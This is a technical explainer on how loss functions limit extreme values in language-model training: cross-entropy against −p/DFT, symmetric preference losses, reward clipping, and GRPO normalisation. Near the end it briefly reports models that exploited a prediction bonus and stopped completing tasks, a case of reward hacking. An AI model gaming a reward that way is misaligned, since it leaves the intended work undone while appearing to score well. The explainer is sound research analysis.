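A correct token given a probability of one in a million adds about 131 times as much to the loss as one given 0.9, but the gradient on its score is only ten times as large. In this respect, cross-entropy is closer to Huber loss than to squared error. Once the correct token's score is far below the others, lowering it by another unit adds about one unit to the loss, as with absolute error. As the token becomes more likely, the gradient shrinks smoothly toward zero. Under squared error, the gradient would keep growing with the size of the error.

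The limit applies to the score, so unusual inputs can still have a large effect on the parameters, as leverage points do in regression.

We could instead apply absolute or squared error to the probability, treating 1 − p as the error. The gradient with respect to the token's score then has magnitude p(1 − p) for absolute error and 2p(1 − p)² for squared error. Both approach zero as p does, because the probability of a very unlikely token hardly changes when its score moves. Even squared error therefore discounts surprising tokens when applied to probabilities, whereas it gives large errors more weight when applied to ordinary residuals.

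### From cross-entropy to losses that discount surprise

Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, compared losses of the form

(1 − p^α)/α

When α is close to zero, p^α is approximately 1 + α log p, so the formula approaches −log p, which is cross-entropy. At α = 1, the formula is 1 − p, the absolute error on the probability. They call this the −p objective because the constant does not affect training.

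The derivative of the loss with respect to p is −p^(α−1), and the derivative of p with respect to the correct token's score is p(1 − p). Multiplying them gives a pull of size

p^α(1 − p)

| Loss | Pull at p = 0.01 | Pull at p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy (α near 0) | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| −p (α = 1) | 0.0099 | 0.09 |
| α = 10 | 10⁻²⁰ | 0.035 |
| Cross-entropy without tokens below 0.2 | 0 | 0.10 |

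The unlikely token produces a gradient about ten times as large as the likely token's under cross-entropy, but only about a ninth as large under −p. The gradient is largest at p = α/(1 + α), which is 0.5 for α = 1 and 0.91 for α = 10.

For any positive α, the loss levels off at 1/α as p falls to zero. These are therefore redescending losses, and their results can depend on the starting point, which in fine-tuning is the pretrained model. The last row of the table is a hard rejection rule.

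Changing α also changes what the model learns to predict. Suppose that after a certain phrase, 60% of the training examples continue with one token and 40% with another. Cross-entropy is lowest when the model predicts 60% and 40%. For α between 0 and 1, the best probabilities are proportional to the true shares raised to the power 1/(1 − α), so α = 0.5 gives 69% and 31%. At α = 1, where the objective is −p, the best prediction gives the more common token 100%, so the model learns the most common outcome instead of the whole distribution. Switching from squared to absolute error has a similar effect, since it changes the best prediction from the mean to the median.

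*Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning* (Hu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows how training concentrates probability on the most common token. If each round reaches the optimum for the current loss weights, it multiplies the model's probabilities by the tokens' true shares and rescales them. When two tokens have true shares of 60% and 40% and the model starts with equal probabilities, ten rounds bring its probabilities to about 98% and 2%.

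### Familiar mathematics and unfamiliar puzzles

Li and colleagues first fine-tuned four models on 67,000 mathematics problems with worked solutions. The models had already learned a lot of mathematics in pretraining and gave the correct next token an average probability of about 0.8. The table shows their average accuracy, in per cent, on five sets of test problems, with 16 randomly sampled answers per problem.

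| Model | Before fine-tuning | Cross-entropy | −p | Tokens below 0.2 dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.9 | 6.5 | 10.6 | 10.3 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.5 | 11.1 | 19.1 | 18.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.0 | 17.0 | 32.8 | 32.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 20.2 | 22.7 | 36.5 | 38.2 |

On problems from AIME 2024, a difficult school competition, cross-entropy even lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, from 6.0% to 2.7%.

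Dropping the unlikely tokens worked about as well as −p, so the exact shape of the weights seems to matter less than keeping those tokens from dominating training. In a further test on the 1.5B model, the least likely tenth of the tokens caused most of cross-entropy's disadvantage, and training on only the most likely tenth gave the best results. The model must already have predicted nearly everything in that tenth, which suggests that the gain came from making existing abilities more reliable rather than from learning new mathematics.

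The advantage disappeared where pretraining had helped less. The next table shows results for medical questions, for puzzles in which a model must read a word drawn in large letters made of keyboard characters, and for questions in seven languages with little training text, such as Wolof and Nepali. Li and colleagues chose the puzzles because they expected pretraining data to contain no puzzles of this kind.

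| Task and model | Before fine-tuning (%) | Cross-entropy (%) | −p (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, LLaMA-3.1-8B | 21.9 | 47.2 | 45.9 |
| Medical, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 18.6 | 35.1 | 35.0 |
| Medical, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27.6 | 33.6 | 33.8 |
| Puzzles, LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0 | 1.3 | 0 |
| Puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 35.2 | 0 |
| Seven languages, LLaMA-3.1-8B | 7.1 | 16.1 | 11.5 |
| Seven languages, Qwen2.5-7B | 7.7 | 16.2 | 13.3 |

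The near-tie on medicine is an average over ten tests, and there were larger differences in both directions on individual tests. With −p, LLaMA-3.1-8B scored 13 points higher on one test and 10 points lower on another.

On the puzzles, the models initially gave the correct tokens average probabilities of 0.01 to 0.07. At 0.01, the gradient of the −p objective is a hundredth the size of cross-entropy's, so training barely moves the model towards the right answer. Training on −p also made Qwen2.5-7B worse. On a measure that gives partial credit for similar spelling, the model scored 45 before fine-tuning and 10 after training on −p, compared with 82 after training on cross-entropy.

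Li and colleagues also compared the two losses on general instructions, using Qwen2.5 models of three sizes. An automated judge preferred answers from the model trained with −p 41% of the time at 3 billion parameters, 50% at 7 billion and 57% at 14 billion. This fits the idea that stronger models benefit more from discounting surprising tokens. But the learning rate was 25 to 50 times lower for the two larger models, so size may not be the only cause.

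### Are surprising tokens noise or new information?

Li and colleagues ran the most direct test, changing only whether the labels were correct. They fine-tuned two models on OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, once with the original labels and once with a small amount of label noise. Both models had answered more than 80% of the questions correctly before fine-tuning.

| Model and loss | Accuracy, original labels (%) | Accuracy, noisy labels (%) |
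|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, cross-entropy | 95.0 | 27.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, −p | 93.4 | 91.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, cross-entropy | 91.0 | 27.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, −p | 86.2 | 85.0 |

With the original labels, a surprising answer was usually a correction to the model's mistake, and the model learned more from it with cross-entropy. With noisy labels, −p was far better. Whether −p is the better choice therefore depends on the quality of the labels as well as the strength of the model. Similarly, in the simplified setting that Li and colleagues analyze mathematically, −p initially reduces a strong model's error faster than cross-entropy only if enough of the training labels are wrong.

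The accuracy of the models trained with cross-entropy fell oddly far, though. Guessing on four-option questions scores 25%, so the noise removed nearly all of the models' ability to answer them. A small share of random errors should still leave the correct answer as the model's most likely prediction, as in the earlier test on mislabelled photographs. Something else about the noise or the training run probably contributed, so these figures are a poor guide to the damage from ordinary labelling errors.

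These experiments resemble the earlier ones on faulty and rare examples, but they measure surprise against a different baseline. In regression, an outlier's residual is its distance from a line fitted to the same data, whereas in fine-tuning, a token is surprising relative to a model that has already learned from a vast amount of other text. A low probability is therefore some outside evidence that the token is wrong if pretraining covered the subject, but little evidence otherwise. In the puzzles, most correct tokens were unlikely under the model, even though they were ordinary examples of the fine-tuning data.

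A surprising token can also be just a different choice of wording, which is neither an error nor new information. For example, a solution can begin with "First" or "To start", and a model that prefers one has nothing to learn from the other. The experiments measured how well models learned from familiar and unfamiliar training data, but did not test inputs that first appear after deployment.

### Replications, and a simpler explanation

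Wu, Zhou and colleagues had already proposed an equivalent of −p, called Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), in *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025). DFT multiplies each token's cross-entropy by the token's current probability and treats that multiplier as a constant, which gives the same gradient, p(1 − p). They derived it from reinforcement learning. A model that samples its own tokens produces the demonstrated one with probability p, so cross-entropy has the same gradient as a scheme that gives a reward of 1/p for producing it. The implied reward is therefore larger for less probable tokens, and multiplying by p makes every reward equal to 1. On the same five mathematics tests, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 37.2% after training with DFT and 23.6% with cross-entropy.

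*Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap on mathematics while training only a small set of added parameters. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 37.5% with DFT and 21.9% with cross-entropy, and the newer Qwen3-4B-Base scored 34.7% with DFT and 20.0% with cross-entropy. On programming, DFT did better than cross-entropy with one of three models and worse with the other two, by 1 and 6 points. In the earlier *Beyond Log Likelihood* experiments, −p scored 77.8% on programming and cross-entropy 74.7%, but with a model that specialised in code.

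With general conversation data, DFT mainly helped preserve the model's mathematical ability. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Matching*, fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on such data. Its accuracy on 500 mathematics problems fell from 48.1% to 28.0% with cross-entropy but only to 47.7% with DFT. However, the two losses had similar averages across twelve reasoning and knowledge scores, at 36.0 and 35.3, both well below the original model's 42.2.

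Part of the advantage on mathematics may come from how the researchers sampled the answers. Suppose a solution has 100 tokens at which a wrong choice would ruin it, and a model gives the right token a probability of 99.5% each time. Picking tokens at random according to these probabilities gets all 100 right only 61% of the time. Raising each probability to 99.95% increases this to 95%. But greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, gets the solution right in both cases. Sharpening the probabilities can therefore improve sampled answers without improving the model's first choices, so *Entropy Regularization* (2026) treats greedy decoding as the fairer test.

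Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *InfoSFT*. The table gives accuracy on the same 500 problems, first with greedy decoding and then with eight sampled answers per problem, where a problem counts as solved if any of the eight is right.

| Model | Greedy: cross-entropy / DFT (%) | Any of eight: cross-entropy / DFT (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 61.6 / 59.2 | 81.1 / 77.0 |
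| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 53.4 / 65.4 | 84.4 / 83.2 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 24.0 / 15.5 | 57.4 / 29.6 |

When Li and colleagues sampled single answers at random from the 1.5B model, −p had beaten cross-entropy on these problems by 65% to 43%. With greedy decoding, cross-entropy had a small lead instead. The comparison is inexact because the two studies differed in some training details, and sharpening can't explain the 12-point advantage that remained for the 7B model. But DFT did worse in every "any of eight" comparison, because its answers varied less. This matters if a developer plans to generate many answers and select the best, or to continue with reinforcement learning.

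Other measurements point to sharpening. When *PriFT* (2026) tracked a training example under DFT, the probabilities of many initially likely tokens quickly approached 1, while those of many unlikely tokens stayed near 0. DFT weights each token by its probability, so early preferences reinforce themselves. Hu and colleagues found that DFT moved the model's probabilities farther from those of the original model than cross-entropy did. So discounting surprising tokens does not necessarily keep a model close to its starting point, even if it preserves many of its first choices.

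Whether discounting helps also depends on the amount of data. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Data Difficulty and the Generalization–Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning*, generated arithmetic problems whose difficulty they could set by the number of steps. DFT could do better than cross-entropy when the training problems were hard and few, but cross-entropy overtook it as the number of examples grew. Discounting difficult tokens limits overfitting when there are few examples, but prevents the model from learning from those tokens when there are many.

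### Better ways to decide which surprises count

Discounting surprising tokens fails most clearly when fine-tuning is meant to teach the model something new. Sabbaghi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on long reasoning traces, which begin with a marker that the model was initially very unlikely to produce. After two passes through the data, accuracy on AMC competition problems rose from 43.7% to 52.4% with cross-entropy but fell to 38.1% with DFT. *Aligning LLMs with Biomedical Knowledge using Balanced Fine-Tuning* (2025) raises the related objection that DFT suppresses dense biomedical content along with stylistic noise.

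Sabbaghi and colleagues' own loss favours tokens of medium probability. It multiplies the cross-entropy gradient by

p × [log(0.93/0.07) − log(p/(1 − p))]

and uses zero when this is negative, which happens for p above 0.93. The resulting pull is 0.07 at p = 0.01 and 0.035 at p = 0.9, so an unlikely token still counts for more than a familiar one, but only about twice as much. This loss also learned the new reasoning format less well than cross-entropy. One pass with cross-entropy followed by one with their loss gave the best results on AIME problems, 20.8% compared with 20.0% for two passes of cross-entropy. The first pass made the new format likely enough for the second loss to refine it.

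The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that difficult reasoning steps are hard to distinguish from noisy tokens by probability alone. Some methods also use the entropy of the model's predictions, which measures how widely the probability is spread across tokens. An unlikely token may be useful information when the probability is spread out, but is more likely to conflict with something the model has learned when nearly all the probability is on one alternative. The idea is plausible, but one such method, EAFT, barely improved on cross-entropy in the mathematics tests in *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT*, scoring 22.7% with Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

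A second model can provide evidence that the first one lacks. *DIAL-OPD* (2026) studies distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher's probabilities. If the student gives a token a probability of 0.08 and the teacher gives it 0.8, the ratio is the same as if they gave it 0.0001 and 0.001, but only in the first case does the teacher rate the token as likely. Replacing tokens that both models rated as very unlikely improved training more than replacing the same number at random. The teacher serves the same purpose as the driver's log in the delivery example, although the teacher can also be wrong about something new.

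### Clipping gradients and filtering text

In pretraining, the usual protection against extreme examples is not a robust loss. Developers compute the average gradient, g, over a large batch of text, and if its length exceeds a limit, c, they shorten it:

g × c/‖g‖

Gradient clipping limits the whole batch's update, whereas Huber loss limits each example's residual before averaging.

Suppose a model has one parameter and a batch has 100 examples. Ninety-nine of them push the parameter down by 1, and a faulty one pushes it up by 1,000. The average push is 9.01 upwards. Clipping the average at 1 reduces it to 1, but the parameter still moves the wrong way, because clipping shrinks the contributions of good and faulty examples by the same factor. If we instead limit each example's push to 1, the average is 0.98 downwards.

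Clipping still helps if such examples are rare. If one batch in 100 contains one, the other 99 batches each move the parameter down by 1, and the bad batch moves it up by 1 instead of 9, so it undoes less of their progress. But clipping doesn't affect faulty tokens whose gradients are too small to trigger it. *GFT* (2026) adapts the idea to individual tokens in fine-tuning. If a token's probability p is below a chosen threshold, it multiplies the token's gradient by p, and it leaves other tokens' gradients unchanged.

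Data filtering removes text before training starts. Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3 describes removing duplicates, applying quality classifiers, and discarding documents with too many tokens that are unusual for the corpus. The last rule removes garbled pages, but it could also remove valid pages in a rare notation. The report on OLMo 2, from the Allen Institute for AI, describes removing documents with long runs of repeated text, which its developers had linked to sudden spikes in the gradient. DeepSeek's report on its V3 model gives a gradient-clipping limit of 1.0. All three models learned to predict text with cross-entropy, and Meta also used standard cross-entropy for supervised fine-tuning. Much of Meta's fine-tuning data consisted of answers that its own models had generated and a reward model had selected. Such answers contain fewer surprising tokens, so choosing the data this way can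 have some of the effect of a robust loss.

Ordinary cross-entropy is still the standard in 2026, according to *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT*. The paper cites DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5 among the systems whose training includes supervised fine-tuning. Li and colleagues suggest that losses like −p might also help late in pretraining, when the model is strong but web text contains many errors, but they did not test this.

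## How do reward models and reinforcement learning limit extreme values?

After fine-tuning a language model on example answers, developers usually train it further with reinforcement learning. The model writes its own answers, a reward model or an automatic check scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Extreme values can come from a wrong human judgement, a bad prediction of future reward, or a single answer with an enormous score.

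### How much one wrong comparison can do

A reward model is usually a language model with one extra layer that turns a prompt and an answer into a single number, r. To train it, developers show people two answers to the same prompt and record which one they prefer. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives the usual loss from a 1952 model by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, in which answer A beats answer B with probability

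exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(r_A) turns this into 1/(1 + exp(−d)), where d = r_A − r_B. The Bradley–Terry loss is the cross-entropy on the recorded choice. If d is the chosen answer's reward minus the rejected answer's, the loss is

log(1 + exp(−d))

The reward model's loss on a pair of responses is log(1 + exp(−d)), where d is the preferred response's score minus the rejected one's. When the model ranks a pair badly wrong, d is large and negative, so the 1 is negligible and the loss is almost exactly −d, which is linear in d. The gradient with respect to d has magnitude 1/(1 + exp(d)), which never exceeds 1.

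The table compares this with squared error, (d − 1)², and the sigmoid loss, 1/(1 + exp(d)). Squared error is smallest when the chosen answer's reward is 1 higher than the rejected answer's. A negative pull moves the two rewards closer together.

| d | Bradley–Terry: loss / pull | Squared error: loss / pull | Sigmoid: loss / pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 10.0 / 1.00 | 121 / 22 | 1.00 / 0.00005 |
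| −1 | 1.31 / 0.73 | 4 / 4 | 0.73 / 0.20 |
| 0 | 0.69 / 0.50 | 1 / 2 | 0.50 / 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.05 / 0.05 | 4 / −4 | 0.05 / 0.05 |

Suppose a labeller clicks the wrong button on a pair whose scores the model separates by 10. The gradient on the score difference is twice as large as for a pair with equal scores under the Bradley–Terry loss, and eleven times as large under squared error. A comparison also has only two possible outcomes, so a labeller cannot enter an extreme value, as the clerk did by typing 114 minutes, and the residual is large only if the model predicts a large score difference.

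A second drawback of squared error is that its best gap for a pair is never above 1, even though gaps add across pairs. The best gap is 2p − 1, where p is the share of people who prefer the first answer. If A beats B 95% of the time and B beats C 95% of the time, the two best gaps of 0.9 put A ahead of C by 1.8, which is above that maximum. Bradley–Terry gaps are log-odds, which can add without limit. In the same example, two gaps of about 2.94 add to 5.89, which means a 99.7% chance that A beats C.

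Many wrong labels can still do harm together, even when each has a limited pull. If labellers flip 20% of the labels at random, a 99% preference looks like a 79% preference, and the best-fitting Bradley–Terry gap shrinks from 4.6 to 1.3. The two answers keep their order, but a network with limited data may also memorise some of the flipped labels. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025) puts the possible share of wrong labels in preference data at over 20%.

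### Losses that cancel random label errors

A loss ℓ is *symmetric* if ℓ(d) + ℓ(−d) equals the same constant, K, for every d. The sigmoid loss is symmetric with K = 1. If a label has probability ε of being flipped, the expected loss is

(1 − ε)ℓ(d) + εℓ(−d) = (1 − 2ε)ℓ(d) + εK

The last term does not depend on the model, so as long as ε is below one half, the model with the lowest expected loss on the noisy labels also has the lowest expected loss on the correct ones.

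*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extends this argument to labellers who err more often in one direction than the other. Swapping the two answers in a pair also swaps the label, so their order in the dataset carries no information. Shuffling that order at random makes both kinds of error occur at the same average rate.

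A test of the idea used 10,000 pairs of handwritten digits, in which larger digits were more likely to win, and some of the training labels were flipped. The table shows the percentage of new pairs in which each reward model picked the larger digit. The ramp loss falls in a straight line from 1 at d = −1 to 0 at d = 1 and is flat outside that range. The unhinged loss is 1 − d.

| Loss | No flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
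|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 89.8 | 73.9 | 58.3 |
| Ramp (symmetric) | 92.2 | 86.8 | 70.8 |
| Sigmoid (symmetric) | 91.2 | 85.6 | 68.8 |
| Unhinged (symmetric) | 77.7 | 74.0 | 61.6 |

Of the three symmetric losses, only the unhinged loss is convex, and it did much worse than the others on clean labels. It pushes the two scores apart equally hard for every pair, including pairs the model already ranks correctly. The experiment did not include squared error.

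The sigmoid loss had a smaller advantage with language models. Nishimori and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which applies the Bradley–Terry loss to the policy's own probabilities instead of training a separate reward model. On Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless answers, flipping 40% of the labels lowered the DPO model's win rate against reference answers from 84.5% to 79.6%. With the sigmoid loss, the win rate fell from 85.8% to 82.1%. On a second dataset, UltraFeedback, DPO fell from 60.3% to 55.5% and the sigmoid version from 63.3% to 60.7%. The sigmoid version was already ahead with the original labels, perhaps because they contained errors.

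The proof assumes every label is equally likely to be wrong, but Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge that people make more mistakes on pairs of similar answers. Symmetric losses also recover only the order of the answers, not the size of the gap between them. The sigmoid and ramp losses, like the −p objective in fine-tuning, give little or no gradient on a pair that the model confidently misranks, even when the label is right.

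Even when each comparison has a limited effect on training, the finished reward model can make very large mistakes. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that a Bradley–Terry model misranked 433 pairs in a standard test, by an average of 3.8 points and by as much as 20. The paper's alternative method, which learns from graded labels such as "slightly better", misranked 282 pairs, none by more than 2.5 points. The numbers of mistakes can be compared fairly, but their sizes may not be comparable, because reward models have no common scale and the new method penalizes large values.

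### Predicting future reward

In many tasks the reward arrives long after the action that earned it. A *value function* is a network that predicts the return, the total future reward, so that training can judge an action immediately. A common training target for the value of an action is

reward now + γ × (highest predicted value at the next step)

where γ is slightly below 1 and discounts later rewards. Developers usually minimise the squared difference between the prediction and this target. Squared error suits a policy that aims for the highest average return, and means add up over successive steps as they do over Uber's road segments. But the target contains the network's own prediction, so an error at one step can spread to the steps before it.

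In 2015, Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind published DQN, an agent that learned to play 49 Atari games from the screen image. Scores vary widely in scale between games, so to use one learning rate for all of them, the team replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1 during training. They also limited the error in each update to the range −1 to 1, which amounts to using a Huber loss with a threshold of 1.

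The first of these limits changes the agent's objective, and Mnih's team noted that the agent could no longer distinguish large rewards from small ones. The second changes only how the network fits its targets, but it can have the same effect. Suppose one action always earns 1 point, and another earns 100 points 5% of the time and nothing otherwise.

| Training method | Predicted value of the safe action | Predicted value of the risky action |
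|---|---|---|
| Squared error, full rewards | 1 | 5 |
| Squared error, clipped rewards | 1 | 0.05 |
| Clipped errors, full rewards | 1 | 0.053 |

The risky action earns five times as much on average, but either form of clipping makes the agent choose the safe one. The safe action would be the right choice if the 100 points came from a fault in the scoring program.

### From regression to classification

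In *Stop Regressing*, Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues (2024) limited the influence of large errors while still predicting the mean. They divided the range of possible returns into bins, and the network assigned each bin a probability, as a language model does for tokens. They replaced each target with a narrow normal distribution spread over about six neighbouring bins, then minimised the cross-entropy between this target and the network's predicted distribution. The mean of the predicted distribution was the predicted value.

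As in a language model, the gradient on each bin's score never exceeds 1 in magnitude, yet the network still learns the whole distribution. For the risky action, it would put about 95% of its probability near 0 and 5% near 100, for a mean of about 5. However, the method cannot represent a return outside the range of its bins.

By then, researchers had found that plain squared error worked better in DQN than other regression losses, so Farebrother and colleagues used it as their main baseline. Classification improved scores by about 30% on Atari games with one type of large network, and by 67% on a set of simulated robot tasks. On variants of Asteroids, larger networks did worse with squared error and slightly better with classification. Giving the network bins but training it with squared error brought no improvement, so the gain came from the cross-entropy loss.

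They also added random amounts of up to 0.1, 0.3 or 1 to the recorded rewards. Performance fell more slowly with classification than with squared error as the noise grew. This supports their view that noisy targets harm classification less, although the test did not include rare, enormous rewards.

Classification has not replaced regression everywhere. Lambert's textbook, dated September 2026, still describes value functions for language models as trained by regression, though many developers have stopped using a value function.

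### One enormous reward in a group

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, compares several answers to the same prompt. The policy writes n answers, which receive rewards r₁ to rₙ, and each answer's score is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation

Training raises the probability of answers with positive scores and lowers the probability of those with negative ones, in proportion to the score.

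Suppose eight answers receive rewards of 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 and 100. The mean is 12.9 and the standard deviation is 32.9. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives 2.65 for the extreme answer, −0.36 for the answers with reward 1, and −0.39 for those with reward 0. If the last reward had been 1 instead of 100, the answers with reward 1 would have received +1 and those with reward 0 would have received −1. The extreme reward therefore makes training discourage good answers almost as strongly as bad ones.

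The extreme answer itself has a limited score, and making its reward a million would barely change it. Let D be the largest deviation from the mean. All deviations add up to zero, so the other n − 1 add up to −D. Their squares have the smallest possible total when they are equal, and that total is D²/(n − 1). The sum of all the squares is n times the variance, s², so

ns² ≥ D² + D²/(n − 1) = D² × n/(n − 1)

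and therefore D/s ≤ √(n − 1). For eight answers the limit is 2.65. Some programs divide by n − 1 instead of n when they compute the variance, which lowers the limit to (n − 1)/√n, or 2.47.

The extreme reward still distorts the training signal for the ordinary answers because it moves the mean. Subtracting the median of the eight rewards, 0.5, gives the answers worth 1 and 0 opposite signs again.

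| Treatment of the eight rewards | Worth 0 | Worth 1 | Worth 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract mean, divide by standard deviation (GRPO) | −0.39 | −0.36 | 2.65 |
| Subtract mean only | −12.9 | −11.9 | 87.1 |
| Subtract median only | −0.5 | 0.5 | 99.5 |
| Subtract median, divide by median distance from it | −1 | 1 | 199 |
| Clip rewards at 1, then GRPO | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ranks from +2 to −2, ties averaged | −1.14 | 0.86 | 2 |

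A median baseline therefore protects the ordinary answers but removes the limit on the extreme one. If the 100 is a fault, training pushes the model hard towards a bad answer. Clipping the rewards first avoids both problems, but if the 100 is genuine, it treats the best answer as no better than the adequate ones.

### Experiments with a median baseline

*MC-GRPO* (Kim, 2026) proposed the fourth treatment in the table to solve a related problem. With only two or four answers per prompt, the group's mean is a noisy estimate of how well the policy usually does, so an answer can get a score with the wrong sign. Kim checked the signs in small groups against those from 128 answers to the same prompt. Wrong signs were most common in groups of two and four, and a median baseline reduced them. When Kim reversed 5% of the signs during training, accuracy fell by about 4%.

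MC-GRPO draws one extra answer so that the group has a middle one, then leaves the middle answer out of the update because its score is zero. The table shows the percentage of school mathematics problems that a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solved correctly. The middle column shows a control that also draws an extra answer but keeps the mean.

| Answers used per prompt | Mean | Mean, one extra answer drawn | Median |
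|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.9 | 79.7 | 83.5 |
| 4 | 81.3 | 80.4 | 84.0 |
| 8 | 84.5 | 83.3 | 84.6 |

The control shows that the extra answer alone does not explain the improvement, at least with four answers per prompt. For the two-answer case, Kim's tables are inconsistent about whether the median version drew three answers or four. Kim also tested models on harder competitions after training them on other problems. With two answers per prompt, accuracy rose from 16.7% to 23.3% on AIME 2024 and from 67.5% to 72.5% on AMC 2023, but the tests are short, so each gain is only about two more problems.

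The accuracy rewards in these experiments ranged only from 0 to 2, so the results concern noise in small groups, not extreme rewards. The formula also has a weakness when rewards take only two values. In an odd-sized group, more than half of the answers then share the median reward, so the median distance from it is zero. Only a small constant in the formula prevents division by zero, and it determines the size of the nonzero scores. The majority of the answers score zero, so all the learning comes from the minority.

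### Ranked rewards and what they discard

In *GOPO*, Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026) replaced the rewards with ranks, arguing that the order of a reward model's scores is more reliable than their size because reward models learn from comparisons. The best answer in a group scores 2, the worst −2, and the others are evenly spaced in between.

They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes and had GPT-5 compare their answers with those of models trained by GRPO. At the end of training, the ranked version of the 8-billion-parameter model won 54–58% of comparisons on summaries and 56–59% on chat, depending on how randomly the models sampled their answers. The 4-billion-parameter model won 49–54% on summaries and 52–55% on chat. Ranked training also reached GRPO's best validation reward in about half as many steps.

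Some of that speed may come from larger updates. With eight answers per prompt, the average squared score is 1.71 under ranking and 1 under GRPO, so the root-mean-square score is 31% larger under ranking at the same learning rate. Choi and colleagues derive this difference and connect it to the faster training. A comparison with GRPO at a higher learning rate would show how much of the gain comes from the ranks rather than the larger updates.

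Ranking can also penalize good answers. Suppose four answers receive rewards of 5.0, 4.9, 4.8 and −10. GRPO gives the first three scores between 0.56 and 0.59. Ranking gives the third −0.67, although it is almost as good as the best. If the −10 marks a dangerous answer, ranking treats it as only one step worse than an excellent one.

The size of the gap between two scores also matters under the Bradley–Terry model. A gap of 0.1 means that people would prefer the higher-scoring answer 52.5% of the time, and a gap of 5 means they would prefer it 99.3% of the time. Training a policy on ranks treats both gaps the same. Discarding the size makes sense only if the reward model's confidence is unreliable, and it would be a poor choice when rewards measure a real quantity, such as minutes of lateness.

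### When dividing by the standard deviation amplifies noise

GRPO has part of the same problem, because dividing by each group's standard deviation gives every group the same overall spread. If seven answers earn 0.50 and one earns 0.51, the last one scores 2.65, the same as if it were the only correct answer among eight. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) proves the corresponding result for the variance that divides by n − 1 instead of n. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that in a group of two, the scores show only which answer earned more, not by how much.

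Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, explain when dividing by the standard deviation of a prompt's rewards does harm. Each reward can be written as the answer's true quality plus noise. If the answers differ greatly in quality, the standard deviation mostly reflects those differences, and dividing by it does little damage. If the answers are about equally good, it mostly reflects noise, and the division enlarges that noise to the scale of a real difference in quality. *RAGEN-2* (2026) gives a lower bound on the resulting error in the gradient that is inversely proportional to the variance of a prompt's rewards. Halving the standard deviation while the noise stays the same therefore quadruples the bound.

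Experiments mostly support this. When Li and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with a reward model's scores, removing the division raised its win rate from 48.7% to 52.6% on a general chat test and from 61.1% to 68.1% on creative writing. Removing it made little difference on mathematics, where the rewards were 0 or 1. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) also found little effect in short runs on school mathematics. Removing both the division and an adjustment for length raised accuracy by 0.3 points in one run and 1.8 in another, about as much as the runs differed.

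Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, reports a much worse failure. Wang trained language models to carry out simulated household tasks, with a reward of 10 for success and a small bonus for predicting what they would observe next. The bonus could change the total reward of an attempt by at most 0.1. But early in training, often every attempt in a group failed, and the bonus then caused most of the differences between rewards. The division cancelled its small size, and it produced scores of 7 to 9. (Wang's program pooled up to 200 steps in a group, so the limit on a score was about 14.)

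The models learned to predict their observations almost perfectly and stopped completing tasks. Making the bonus ten times smaller did not help, because the division also cancelled that change. When Wang removed only the division, the models did about as well as those trained without the bonus.

Dividing by the group's standard deviation can help with hard prompts. Without the division, a group with one correct answer in eight has a total squared score of 0.875, compared with 2 for an evenly split group, so it has less influence on training. With the division, both totals are 8. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) describes a trade-off in which extra weight on very hard and very easy prompts can help the model learn the hard ones, but training no longer simply maximises the average success rate. Dr. GRPO omits the division, while DAPO keeps it but skips groups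 in which all rewards are equal.

Omitting the division also removes the limit of √(n − 1), so an extreme reward has its full effect. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* analyses a compromise that divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch. Groups whose rewards barely differ then have little influence, but one extreme reward shrinks the scores of every group in the batch.

### Pass-or-fail rewards

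Many developers give mathematics and programming answers a reward of 1 if they pass an automatic check and 0 if they fail, so no answer can earn an extreme reward such as 100. Dividing by the standard deviation of a group's rewards also has less effect. In a group of eight answers that includes both passes and failures, the sample standard deviation (which divides by n − 1) is always between 0.354 and 0.535, so the division can change one group's weight relative to another's by a factor of at most 1.51.

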